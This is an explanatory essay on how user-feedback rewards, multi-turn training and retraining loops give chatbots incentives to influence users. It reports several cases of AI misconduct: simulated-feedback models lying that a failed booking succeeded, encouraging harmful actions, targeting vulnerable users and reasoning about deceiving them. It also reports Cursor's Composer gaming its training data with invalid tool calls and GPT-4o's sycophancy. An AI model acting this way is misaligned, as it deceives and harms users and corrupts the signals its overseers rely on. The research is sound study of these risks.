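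Meta did train a policy on a user reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart (a "Love Reaction"). They chose hearts partly because hearts correlate with retention. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both send more hearts and stay longer. The researchers also considered retention itself as a signal, but warned that signals so far in the future can be much harder to model.

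They combined the heart score with scores for helpfulness and safety, then compared a low and a higher weight on hearts with a version that ignored them, using at least a million prompts for each. The low weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and the higher weight raised it by 28%. About one reply in a thousand received a heart before the change, so even the larger increase added fewer than three hearts per 10,000 replies. The average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.46 with the low weight and to 1.28 with the higher one.

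Training also pushed the models toward ending conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% at the higher weight, and both models asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often send a heart when they are saying goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model had learned this association, and training against it led the policy to say goodbye to users who hadn't finished talking.

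Chai's continuation label would have discouraged the same farewells, because it counted the last replies of a conversation as failures. Developers might call both signals engagement, even though Chai's rewards keeping the user talking and the other rewards a warm goodbye. Judging a training set-up therefore requires knowing exactly which event counted as a success and how long after the response it could happen.

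*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent report from Meta, describes using a mixture of labels to train character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the aim of increasing engagement. The main reward model learned from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they seemed when they read them. Other models predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Reinforcement learning used fixed conversation histories and changed only the next reply.

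The team decided against using the predictions of user behaviour directly in reinforcement learning, because users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often ignored useful clarifying questions. Instead, the team used the predictions to help choose which sampled replies to fine-tune on. This limits how far the policy can optimise for the predictions, but selecting samples by score still favours replies that seem likely to keep the user talking.

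Seven of the eight models that Meta released after launch increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% in how widely people used the chatbots and up to 19.4% in how much active users engaged. For the eighth, the reward model trained on user traffic scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The policy had learned to raise the reward model's scores without producing the behaviour they were meant to predict, much as the "bye" model had.

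Chai has since moved from choosing among replies to training the policy. In *CHAI AI: Post Training to Achieve SOTA MoE* (2026), the company announced that a model trained with GSPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, had raised day-30 retention by 4%. This result alone doesn't show that the training rewarded retention, because better-written replies could also bring people back, even if every label came from someone who only read the replies.

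A user's return also doesn't show that a chatbot is doing them good. In August 2026, PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* described a Stanford University study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, another app for talking to AI characters. Heavier use was associated with lower well-being among people with few close contacts offline. This may be because lonely people use the app more, so the study can't establish that the chatbots caused harm. But a label that records only whether someone returned would count a person who benefits and a person who is becoming dependent as equal successes.

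## Follow the credit through a conversation

If an episode includes a person's replies, training can reward the language model for influencing that person. What the model writes affects how the person answers, and those answers can raise or lower the score. This can happen even with a fixed reward model, as long as it scores the conversation after the person has replied.

A long conversation in the prompt does not have this effect by itself. Meta, for example, trained its character chatbots with fixed histories, so no user's answer to the new reply could affect the score. Credit can pass through a person only if their answer comes after one of the policy's choices and before the episode ends.

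### When a user writes the second word

In the two-word example, the opening A always leads to a word that scores 1, and B does so a quarter of the time. Suppose the policy now writes only the opening, and a user supplies the second word with the same frequencies as before. If the policy opens with A with probability $p$, the expected score is

$$J=p+0.25\,(1-p)$$

When the policy wrote both words, A's lead over B disappeared once it learned to finish B well. Training doesn't change how this user answers, so A's lead stays at 0.75. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always opens with A.

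With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each opening's starting probability by its exponentiated expected score, since it can't reweight the user's replies. Because A and B start out equally likely, this gives

$$\pi^*(A)=\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{e^{1/\beta}+e^{0.25/\beta}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.75/\beta}}$$

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Probability of A if the policy writes both words | Probability of A if the user writes the second |
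|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Who writes the second word hardly matters when the penalty is heavy, but when it is light, the policy that relies on a user for that word moves much further towards A, because it has no other way to get a good ending.

So far the policy has only adapted to the user's habits, but it can also influence them. Suppose a third opening adds a hint to B, and the hint raises the chance of the scoring reply from 25% to 60%. If this opening starts out as likely as plain B, then at $\beta=0.5$ the best policy makes it $e^{0.35/0.5}$, or about two, times as likely as plain B. This increase comes only from the hint's effect on the user. The calculation is the same whether the hint is a helpful clarification or pressure.

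### Training on whole conversations

Developers have good reason to include the user's replies, because the value of a response often depends on them. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that doesn't have enough information to answer well. Asking for details may work better than answering at once, but a rater can't easily tell without seeing the user's reply and how the chatbot uses it.

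In their method, the policy holds two conversations that start from the same prompt, and a preference model estimates which of the finished conversations is better. Write $x_h$ for the conversation up to the policy's turn $h$, $y_h$ for what the policy writes there, and $x_{H+1}$ for the finished conversation. The value of a turn is

$$Q(x_h,y_h)=\mathbb{E}\Big[P(x_{H+1}\succ\pi')-\alpha\sum_{h'=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}_{h'}\;\Big|\;x_h,y_h\Big]$$

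Here $P(x_{H+1}\succ\pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers this conversation to one held by a comparison policy $\pi'$, and $\mathrm{KL}_{h'}$ is the divergence from the starting model at each remaining turn, penalized with weight $\alpha$. The average is over everything that could follow, including the user's replies, so a turn gets credit for steering the user towards replies that improve the conversation.

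The researchers tested this on a simulated teacher and student, in conversations of roughly ten turns. The student had a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on work, which the teacher had to discover. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preference judgments. The researchers instructed it to favour clear and enthusiastic teaching, and also a student who felt comfortable asking questions and challenging ideas, so the student's behaviour counted towards the teacher's reward.

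For comparison, they trained teachers on judgements of single turns, asking the judge to consider each turn's effect on the whole conversation. With the usual kind of reward model, Gemini Ultra preferred the teacher trained on whole conversations 82% of the time for a 3-billion-parameter model, but only 55% for a 770-million-parameter model. When the researchers used their own algorithm, which learns from direct comparisons instead of a score, it preferred the whole-conversation teacher to the same single-turn teachers 95% of the time for the larger model and 72% for the smaller. Seeing how a conversation turned out was thus more useful than guessing, though the judge was a language model and another language model played the student.

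They also trained a simulated car dealer whose reward was the sale price of a car. This reward depended entirely on the customer's decision. Explaining the car's merits and wearing the customer down would earn the same reward if they led to the same price.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use a different method, which scores one response at a time by simulating what happens next. For each candidate response, a language model playing the user continues the conversation with the assistant. The response's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

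$$\text{score}=\text{task success}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)+\text{judge's rating}$$

Task success might be the accuracy of a final answer or the similarity of a finished document to a reference document. The middle term penalises long conversations, and $\lambda$ sets how steep the penalty is. Another language model rates qualities such as engagement from 0 to 1. The researchers compared looking ahead one, two and three turns, and found that looking further ahead generally improved the results.

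They trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way. On a document-writing task, its interactivity rating rose to 92 out of 100, compared with 62 for the original model when prompted to ask questions. The documents' similarity to the reference rose only from 35.0 to 36.8. Accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The largest improvement was in interactivity, which the judge's part of the reward was meant to encourage. In a study with 201 real users, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and the task took 10.4% less time. An incentive to influence what a user says next can simply lead a model to ask what tone an article should have.

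The training data for this method can look like ordinary single-response data. Wu and colleagues used the simulated scores to rank responses, then trained on the resulting pairs with DPO, among other methods. Someone who saw only the pairs would not know that the ranking depended on a user's later replies. To find out, they would have to ask how the developers calculated the scores. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists several other ways to extend DPO and related methods from single responses to whole conversations.

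### When the person's preferences can change

A conversation can change what a person wants, and it is then unclear which of their preferences the score should reflect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this problem. The person has a cognitive state $c_t$ at each step, which covers anything that affects how they judge the system, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action $a_t$ can change that state, and the same action can get a different rating in a different state. If the person rates each action as it happens, the system's total reward over $H$ steps is

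$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{c_t}(a_t)$$

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing the theories turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the system then does nothing for a step, he goes back to his original state.

| Bob's state before the action | Rating for doing nothing | Rating for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
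| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob hates the first conspiracy theory, so showing it costs 100. After that, he gives each one a rating of 100.

| Number of steps | Total if the system never shows them | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

Over $H$ steps, leaving Bob alone earns a total of $10H$, and turning him into a conspiracy theorist earns $100H-200$. Switching between the two partway through does no better at any of these lengths, so the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever the conversation lasts at least three steps. The whole gain comes from raising his later ratings.

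Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and can't change back, and actions have predictable effects. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward after changing the person than without doing so, every optimal policy makes the change once the episode is long enough, because the later gains eventually outweigh any one-off loss of reward. Longer episodes can also discourage some kinds of influence, since clickbait that gets a click now may lose the user's trust later.

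Carroll and colleagues argue that Bob ending up happy with what he sees justifies the policy only if we can add up ratings from two versions of Bob who disagree. The original Bob could try to prevent the change by rating conspiracy theories even lower, but the later Bob could respond by raising his ratings, and the model has no rule for where this should stop.

The same numbers fit a case where influence seems much more acceptable. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it has, she is glad and wants it to continue. The two examples are mathematically identical, so no formula based only on the ratings can allow one and rule out the other, and someone has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

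### Whose preferences give the score

A developer could try to remove the incentive by scoring every action according to the person's initial preferences:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{c_0}(a_t)$$

The original Bob would then be safe, because each conspiracy theory would reduce the reward by 100 no matter what he came to think of it. But if the developer measured his preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy would always show him more conspiracy theories, even if he lost interest and asked it to stop. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again later might not help, because he might only repeat the preference that the system had kept in place.

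They describe a similar risk for a therapy chatbot. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on what a user, Charlie, currently likes, then uses it to train the chatbot on long simulated conversations. If Charlie currently approves of some unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may learn to encourage them, even if he would soon have started to question them on his own.

In these examples the score no longer depends on the person's current state, but the system can still gain from controlling that state if it affects something else that matters to the score. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a player starts out caring about delivering finished dishes, but comes to enjoy handling onions after handling some. The player then delivers fewer dishes, which lowers the score under the initial preferences, so the best policy is to keep the player away from the onions. People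 in conversations also act on what they want, so scoring by fixed preferences can give a system a reason to stop a person from changing their mind.

Scoring a system's actions by a person's initial preferences can even lead the person to lose those preferences. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that scores its actions by his original ambition should encourage him to become a poet and stay one, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

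A rating given after the conversation leaves the most room for influence. After seeing a conspiracy theory, Bob rates the decision to show it at 100, but he would have rated doing nothing at 10. If the developer asks him only at the end, changing his mind earns the system more reward, even in a one-step episode. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF can be seen this way, since a labeller gives a verdict after reading the whole response, which may have affected their judgement. They admit that this stretches the idea of a changing preference. If each response instead counts as a single step, ordinary RLHF looks like training with a horizon of one.

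For a conversation, the question is who gives the score and when:

| Source of the score | How influencing the user can raise it |
|---|---|
| The user rates each reply as it arrives | A change in the user now can raise later ratings |
| The user rates the whole conversation at the end | A change at any point can raise the one rating that counts |
| A standard fixed in advance, such as the user's initial preferences | The user can be led to do what the standard favours, or kept from moving away from it |
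| An outside judge reads the conversation | The user's replies can make the conversation look better |

Lang and colleagues' simulated teacher belongs in the last row. It could gain by getting the student to sound engaged, but not by persuading the student to give it a higher mark. CollabLLM combines a fixed standard for task success with an outside judge's rating for engagement. Talking the user into wanting a different document would not have raised the assistant's score for task success, because the reference document stayed the same. Influencing how the user responded could still have raised the engagement rating.

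### Training on simulated thumbs-up feedback

Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns when the score comes from the person it is talking to. In a larger experiment that included the booking and therapy tests, they repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training.

In each round, the current model talked to simulated users. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings within each conversation, then treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs. The updated model then began the next round.

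Every reply in a selected conversation got the same label. If a conversation had two turns, the first reply could therefore receive credit for a high rating on the second. Whether this matters depends on the environment:

| Environment | Turns | What the model learned | What earned the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: a user feels tempted by a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage the habit | Immediate approval |
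| Political questions: a user asks about a topic they have strong views on | 1 | To agree, however extreme the view | Immediate approval |
| Booking assistance: the booking tool fails, unseen by the user | 2 | To say that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it | Mainly immediate approval |
| Action advice: a user wonders whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the risks and encourage the user | Approval, including later approval that depended on what the user did |

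Action advice is the clearest case of the assistant getting credit for a later effect on a person. After the assistant gave advice, a language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead. The simulation then drew an outcome and added it to the conversation. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the assistant's next reply more highly.

Suppose a cautious reply gets a 7 and the next reply gets a 6, for an average of 6.5. An encouraging reply gets a 6, but the user goes ahead, enjoys it and gives the next reply a 9, for an average of 7.5. Training would favour the encouraging reply, although the user liked it less at the time. The trained model greatly increased how often users took the harmful action. We can't tell from this how much of the increase came from the later ratings, because some users may also have liked the encouragement itself.

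A second turn is much less necessary to explain the booking results, because lying about the booking was rewarded immediately. Trying to talk the user out of the trip, perhaps by mentioning bad weather at the destination, is closer to steering because it changes what the user wants to do next and so avoids the awkward admission.

The two single-turn environments had no later turn to reward, yet they produced some of the most disturbing replies. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model praised the plan and suggested how to avoid discovery. An incentive to please someone can therefore lead to serious harm even when no credit passes between turns, and shortening the episode to one reply would not have prevented this harm.

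Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four environments. Results were similar with Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one small model.

### Learning which users to target

Each user in the therapy test came with a short background note. The model could pick out the vulnerable 2% of users because their notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

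Follow-up experiments, in which half the users were vulnerable, showed that the clue didn't have to be so obvious. In one version the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to behave harmfully with people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to exploit people described as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful.

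Another version had no background note and only slight clues in the opening message. The model struggled to tell users apart when the conversation lasted one turn, but easily did so when it lasted two. When both groups started with identical messages, the model could tell them apart only by their replies, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. A longer conversation thus gives a policy more information about the user and more time to influence them.

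In one respect, this makes user ratings riskier than ratings from paid labellers. A model usually knows nothing about the labeller who will judge its response, so it can only learn tricks that work on labellers in general. With users, it can learn a different trick for each kind of person.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm while still training on user feedback. They first mixed in examples of good and bad behaviour from two public safety datasets. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

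The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried several versions:

- a general instruction to look for harmful behaviour by the assistant
- a written set of principles
- a five-point scale of harm, with a strict cut-off
- using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and political tests, the judge detected most of the harmful conversations. The models still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained, because users' ratings continued to favour the most extreme of these.

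In the booking and advice tests, the two environments with more than one turn, the judge often missed the harm. Filtering could stop the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. This is harder for a judge to detect than a reply that praises theft, because a doubt about the weather can sound reasonable even when it serves to hide a failed booking. The filter changed which ways of pleasing the user were available, but the model was still rewarded just as much for pleasing them.

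The researchers also looked at the reasoning that the models wrote when asked to think before replying. A model trained on the therapy test almost always justified its harmful advice as being good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. It often also wrote that it was willing to manipulate or deceive the user for their own good. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer, so the researchers drew no firm conclusions about intent.

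### How far the simulations go

Some of the situations in these experiments were artificial, as were the users. The booking tool always failed, and people who tried something harmful always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge. They argue from the 2% result that a small minority of real users giving this kind of feedback would be enough to produce it.

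They add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms, including Chai, that are among the few publicly known to train on some form of user feedback. That fits their results, but it doesn't show that the training caused the behaviour.

The experiments also provide no evidence of lasting changes like Bob's. The researchers chose the term "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering" because their models exploited flaws in how users gave ratings rather than changing the users' values more deeply. Even in the advice test, the user made one decision and then rated one more reply.

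If the conspiracy example is a good guide, a policy should have more to gain from changing someone when episodes are longer. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with conversations of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. That is plausible, but the result fits equally well with the policy having little more to gain from longer conversations in these environments.

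## Look for effects that return through retraining and model selection

Even if each training episode is a single response, developers can end up favouring responses for their effects months later. Developers repeatedly collect new data, retrain, and choose which model to release. These steps form the outer loop, and each can depend on how an earlier model affected its users.

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that any deployed model can be viewed as a reinforcement learning system once its developers update it with new data. They treat successive GPT models as parts of one larger adaptive system. This view helps us notice the feedback loop between deployment and retraining, but it doesn't establish that the loop rewards any particular behaviour.

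A later effect of a model's behaviour creates a real incentive only if it meets two conditions. First, the effect must feed back into the training or selection of the same lineage, meaning that model or successors that inherit its weights, data or design. Second, training or selection must credit the effect to the behaviour that caused it, so that this behaviour becomes more likely relative to the alternatives.

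### Preferences from people the last model influenced

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production RLHF is rarely a single pass, because developers keep updating the preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models. The people who supply the new preferences may have spent months using the previous model.

Suppose people at first like flattering and plain replies equally. After months with a chatbot that often flatters, they prefer the flattering reply 60% of the time. A new reward model fitted to their choices scores flattering replies $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ points higher. If the starting model uses both styles equally and the KL penalty has weight 0.2, the optimal policy flatters 88% of the time.

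The first training run did not reward flattery for changing people's taste, because both styles scored the same then. The second run rewards flattery because people now like it, whatever the reason. If the chatbot had changed their taste another way, such as by remarking that blunt assistants are rude, the second run would still reward flattery and not the remark. But when the same behaviour both changes people's taste and suits the new taste, retraining strengthens it anyway. Williams and colleagues' repeated training on simulated feedback doesn't test this, since their users' tastes did not change from one round to the next.

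The loop can be very fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with its model, turns users' reactions into rewards, and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. In an earlier account of another model, Cursor called its approach unusual because most providers used fixed datasets or paid labellers and released new models every few months.

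Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so the reward can go to the edit that caused the response. If the model also changes how someone works over the following month, that change affects the rewards of whichever versions of the model they use later.

Composer also learned to influence which of its outputs entered the training data. The team originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, which is a faulty instruction to, for example, read a file. The model learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Failed attempts had negative weight in training, while discarded examples had none, so training made attempts at hard tasks less probable. Invalid calls then became more probable because the probabilities must add up to one. This effect meets both conditions because the invalid calls changed the model's next update, and that update favoured more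 invalid calls. The team fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

The model later began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

### Training text written by earlier models

Maximum-likelihood training is no longer fully consequence-blind once earlier models have written or influenced the training text. According to janus, it's unclear what a model should output when it is predicting itself. Training on such text is common. OpenAI, for example, fine-tunes on ideal responses written by "humans or existing models".

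If a model is retrained on its own text without any selection, the average gradient is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient in reinforcement learning. A finite sample adds random errors, which can build up over many rounds, but they don't favour a text for its effects.

A model could still have a lower loss on its own text if that text were more predictable. In the two-word example, a model that opens with A half the time has an average loss of 1.386 on its own output, while one that always opens with A has a loss of zero. Gradient descent doesn't act on this difference, because it treats the collected text as fixed. But if a developer let several models write their own training sets and kept whichever then had the lowest loss, the developer would choose the model that always opens with A.

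Selection by users has a different effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model produces $K$ samples, a user picks one, and the next model learns to predict the picks. Some image generators similarly offer four pictures and let the user choose one to enlarge. At least one public dataset consists of pictures users chose this way.

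If the user picks sample $x_k$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x_k)}$, where $r$ is its score, then for very large $K$ the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Each round multiplies a sample's probability by its exponentiated score. After $t$ rounds, the model's distribution equals the RLHF optimum with a KL penalty of weight $1/t$, even though every round used ordinary maximum likelihood and the model never received a score. In the two-word example with scores of 0 and 1, the probability of A is 0.66 after one round and 0.74 after two, matching the optima for penalty weights of 1 and 0.5. With only four samples to choose from, one round raises the probability of A to 0.63.

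Adding the original data back in each round limits the change. If half of each training set is original text and $K$ is large, the probability of A settles at about 0.61 instead of approaching 0.8. Ferbach and colleagues prove that with such a mixture, the average of $e^r$ stays above its starting value, provided the scores varied initially. These results assume that each model fits its data perfectly, and the experiments used simple synthetic data and small images. They show that selection can change a model's outputs, but not how strongly it affects a language model trained on a mixture of web text.

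The reason people keep a text determines how far into the future this credit reaches. The next model learns what reads well if people repost replies because they like the wording, but it learns from text selected for its results if they repost only advice that worked. This is true even though the model's own loss still treats the text as fixed.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a later self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the clearest experiments on how an outer loop changes what a system learns. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by learning about its users or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

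Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the learning algorithm would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it wouldn't. Carroll and colleagues make a similar distinction between removing an incentive, for example by preventing a system from affecting people, and hiding it by training the system as though its outputs didn't affect them. Short episodes can hide an incentive without removing it, and a change elsewhere in the training process may then reveal it.

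To test this, Krueger and colleagues had a learner play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The reward in each round was:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next by 1. A system that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set each learner to value only its present reward, so a learner passed the test by defecting. Cooperation meant that the set-up had favoured an action for its effect on later reward.

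| Learning method | Result |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, with no weight on later rewards | Learned to defect |
| REINFORCE inside population-based training | Often cooperated, especially with large populations and short intervals |
| REINFORCE inside a second REINFORCE loop that added up rewards over several rounds | Sometimes cooperated, but not when the outer loop counted only one round |
| Q-learning, with no weight on later rewards | Mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, given a special starting point |

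Population-based training runs many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The researchers ranked the learners by their reward in the last round of each interval.

Cooperation still appeared when the interval was only one round long, so the outer loop didn't need to add up rewards over time. A learner that usually cooperates has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to earn 0, while one that usually defects tends to earn −0.5. A cooperator that switches to defection earns 0.5 once and then drops to −0.5. The ranking therefore often favours cooperators, although each learner's own gradient pushes it towards defection.

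Q-learning failed for a related reason. It estimates an action's value from the rewards that followed it in the past, and the learner had mostly cooperated when its previous action was also cooperation. It failed only from a contrived start, with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and the previous action set to cooperation. Without such a start, it always defected. PPO is a policy-gradient method, so in this respect it is closer to REINFORCE, which passed, than to Q-learning.

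A second test used ordinary supervised learning. The learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero. If it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first became perfectly predictable in the next round. This added at least 0.25 to the squared error in the current round but could reduce the next round's error by more. Learners trained with plain gradient descent did not raise their second prediction to make the next round easier, while large populations under population-based training often did.

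The proposed fix, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy benefits, so cooperation no longer improves the first learner's rank. Swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in both tests, although small populations with an interval of one round still cooperated up to about 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation.

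In a more realistic simulation, twenty news recommenders chose articles for users whose interests and loyalty changed in response. Population-based training, which kept the most accurate recommenders, improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. Swapping did little to prevent this. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable there because the groups of users became less alike, so the best recommendations for one group no longer suited another.

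These environments were very simple, and the outer loop compared up to 1,000 learners at short intervals. Chatbot developers compare far fewer models, so the experiments show that the mechanism can work but not how strong it would be for a chatbot. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, which proposes a version for language models, points out that the experiments also test learning algorithms rather than finished models.

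### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained its update to GPT-4o using a reward from users and chose the model based on users' behaviour. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model was too supportive and often insincere.

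In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The model did well in most offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. These tests measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

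The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.

For The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, one that neither account mentions by name. Engineers narrowed many candidate models to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more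 likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplished what they came for, and that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. It also describes changes to how the company uses feedback and a plan to measure usefulness over a longer period. Longer-term measures can expose flattery that people soon tire of, but if the measure is return visits, it can also favour a model that people find hard to leave.

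### What selection adds to gradient training

The thumbs-up reward worked through gradients, which could make some kinds of reply more probable because users had liked similar ones. It didn't reward a reply for bringing someone back the next day. The A/B test could count that visit because it compared whole models over a period of use. If the reporting is right, HH gained an advantage from an effect that its ratings did not measure.

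HH's flattering style came from training, before the A/B test. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The case is therefore evidence that return visits can influence which model is released, but not that gradient updates trained GPT-4o to seek those visits.

Selection also assigns credit much less precisely. Suppose the return rates of five candidates are drawn from a normal distribution, and the developer picks the candidate with the highest rate. On average, that candidate's rate is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A trait that has a correlation of 0.5 with return visits will, on average, be about 0.58 standard deviations above its own mean in the chosen candidate, whether it caused the visits or only accompanied something else that did.

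A choice among five models conveys at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, bits of information, whereas a training run can adjust a model after thousands of scored responses, so one release decision is a weak way to teach a complicated strategy. It can still favour a trait that training has already produced, and repeated decisions can add up if developers build each new set of candidates from the last winner. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, which limited how much it could influence later models this way.

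GPT-4o itself had a longer influence. OpenAI withdrew it when releasing GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026). The company says this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described that model's most-used version as warmer. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o for good, 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put this at perhaps 100,000 people, some of whom protested.

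Here an earlier model's warmth affected what some users wanted, and their requests led developers to make later models warmer. This feedback reinforced warmth within the same lineage, but through people's decisions rather than a reward formula. Nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4o's training rewarded it for winning this support in advance. OpenAI retired the model despite the protests, so developers can break such a loop.

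### Feedback loops that create no incentive

Many feedback loops change the data without giving any behaviour an advantage. Suppose a candidate model gets its users into a habit that raises their daily return rate from 40% to 42%. If each candidate keeps its own group of users throughout an A/B test, this one leads by two percentage points. But if the habit spreads through the whole population after release, it raises the return rate equally for every candidate in the next test.

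Moving users between candidates every day would also spread the benefit, much as context swapping does. But a candidate that taught its users something useful would lose credit for that too.

| Loop | Does the effect return to the lineage? | Does the behaviour that caused it get credit? |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's own users form a habit during an A/B test | Yes, if later models build on the winner | Yes, but so does everything else about the candidate |
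| A released model changes everyone's habits before the next test | Yes | No, if all the new candidates benefit equally |
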